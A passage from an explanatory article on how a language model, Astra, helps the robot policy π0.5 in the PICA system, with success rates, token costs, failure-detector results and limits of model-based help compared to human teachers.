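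Astra can hand control straight back to π0.5, steer the arm itself, or choose among up to five stored positions from earlier successful runs. If it chooses a stored position, a program moves the arm there and π0.5 continues. This resembles SAVED, the surgical robot's method of staying near states that worked before, but Astra also compares the camera images. If the robot has dropped an object, even a stored position close to the arm may be unsuitable.

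Sun, Li and colleagues tested the system on a physical SO-101 arm, which stacked blocks, tidied a desk and moved a pepper. Each method had 30 attempts. Tokens are the units of text and image data that Astra processes:

| Measure | π0.5 alone | Astra alone | π0.5 with Astra's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 70.0% | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Steps controlled by Astra | 0% | 100% | 13.6% |
| Control steps per second | 14.7 | 0.35 | 12.6 |
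| Tokens per attempt | 0 | 4.57 million | 0.43 million |

If Astra's help made no difference, a gap as large as that between 70.0% and 93.3% would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Astra alone reached 86.7%, only two attempts short of 93.3%, so the clear advantages over Astra alone are in speed and cost.

The small network learned from 60 recorded runs on the arm, 20 of them failures, so this robot also had to fail first. In a simulated test on 800 recorded runs, the network detected 20 of 21 failures but also raised an alarm in 35 runs that succeeded without help, so nearly two out of three alarms would have been unnecessary. A second version of the network started with no training and learned as it worked. It detected 10% of failures after 20 simulated practice attempts and 97% after 200.

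A failure here means π0.5 ran out of time. The network doesn't learn to distinguish a gripper that is stuck from one that is about to push a peg off the table. Checks run once every five steps, so four votes take at least 15 steps, or about a second at the arm's speed. That is too slow for a slipping plate.

### Which kinds of help a model can give

Some of the teacher's work is much cheaper when a model does it. An unnecessary call uses tokens but doesn't interrupt anyone, so the robot can ask more often. Models can still be expensive, though. Huang and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on model use across all their experiments. Sun, Li and colleagues cite an earlier project in which Astra controlled a robot directly, at $36.40 per successful attempt.

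When Astra steers the arm through a difficult step, it does roughly what a teacher does in a demonstration. But it has only the robot's own arm to work with, so it can't reset anything out of reach, and a peg that rolls off the table is still a dead end. In one RAX task, the robot pushed pegs so firmly into their holes that it couldn't pull them out, and the operator had to remove them.

Confirmation is harder to delegate. A model may be able to estimate how likely a plate is to break, but the acceptable risk depends on what the plate is worth to its owner. The owner would have to state that value in advance, as the operator does in Derner's table of penalties.

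A model may also share the blind spots of the agent it is helping. GPT-6 Astra, the helper in PICA, was one of the four models that never removed the clear lid in *LEAF*. A person standing beside the robot can touch the box and feel the lid. In RAX, the human operator told the agent to stand up before lifting the bucket.

A helper that could detect when a task was beyond it could hand the decision to a person. In the software tests that Plaut describes, language-model agents were safer when they could quit, but Astra cannot quit in PICA. It can return control to π0.5 or correct the arm's position, and if neither works, the attempt continues until time runs out.
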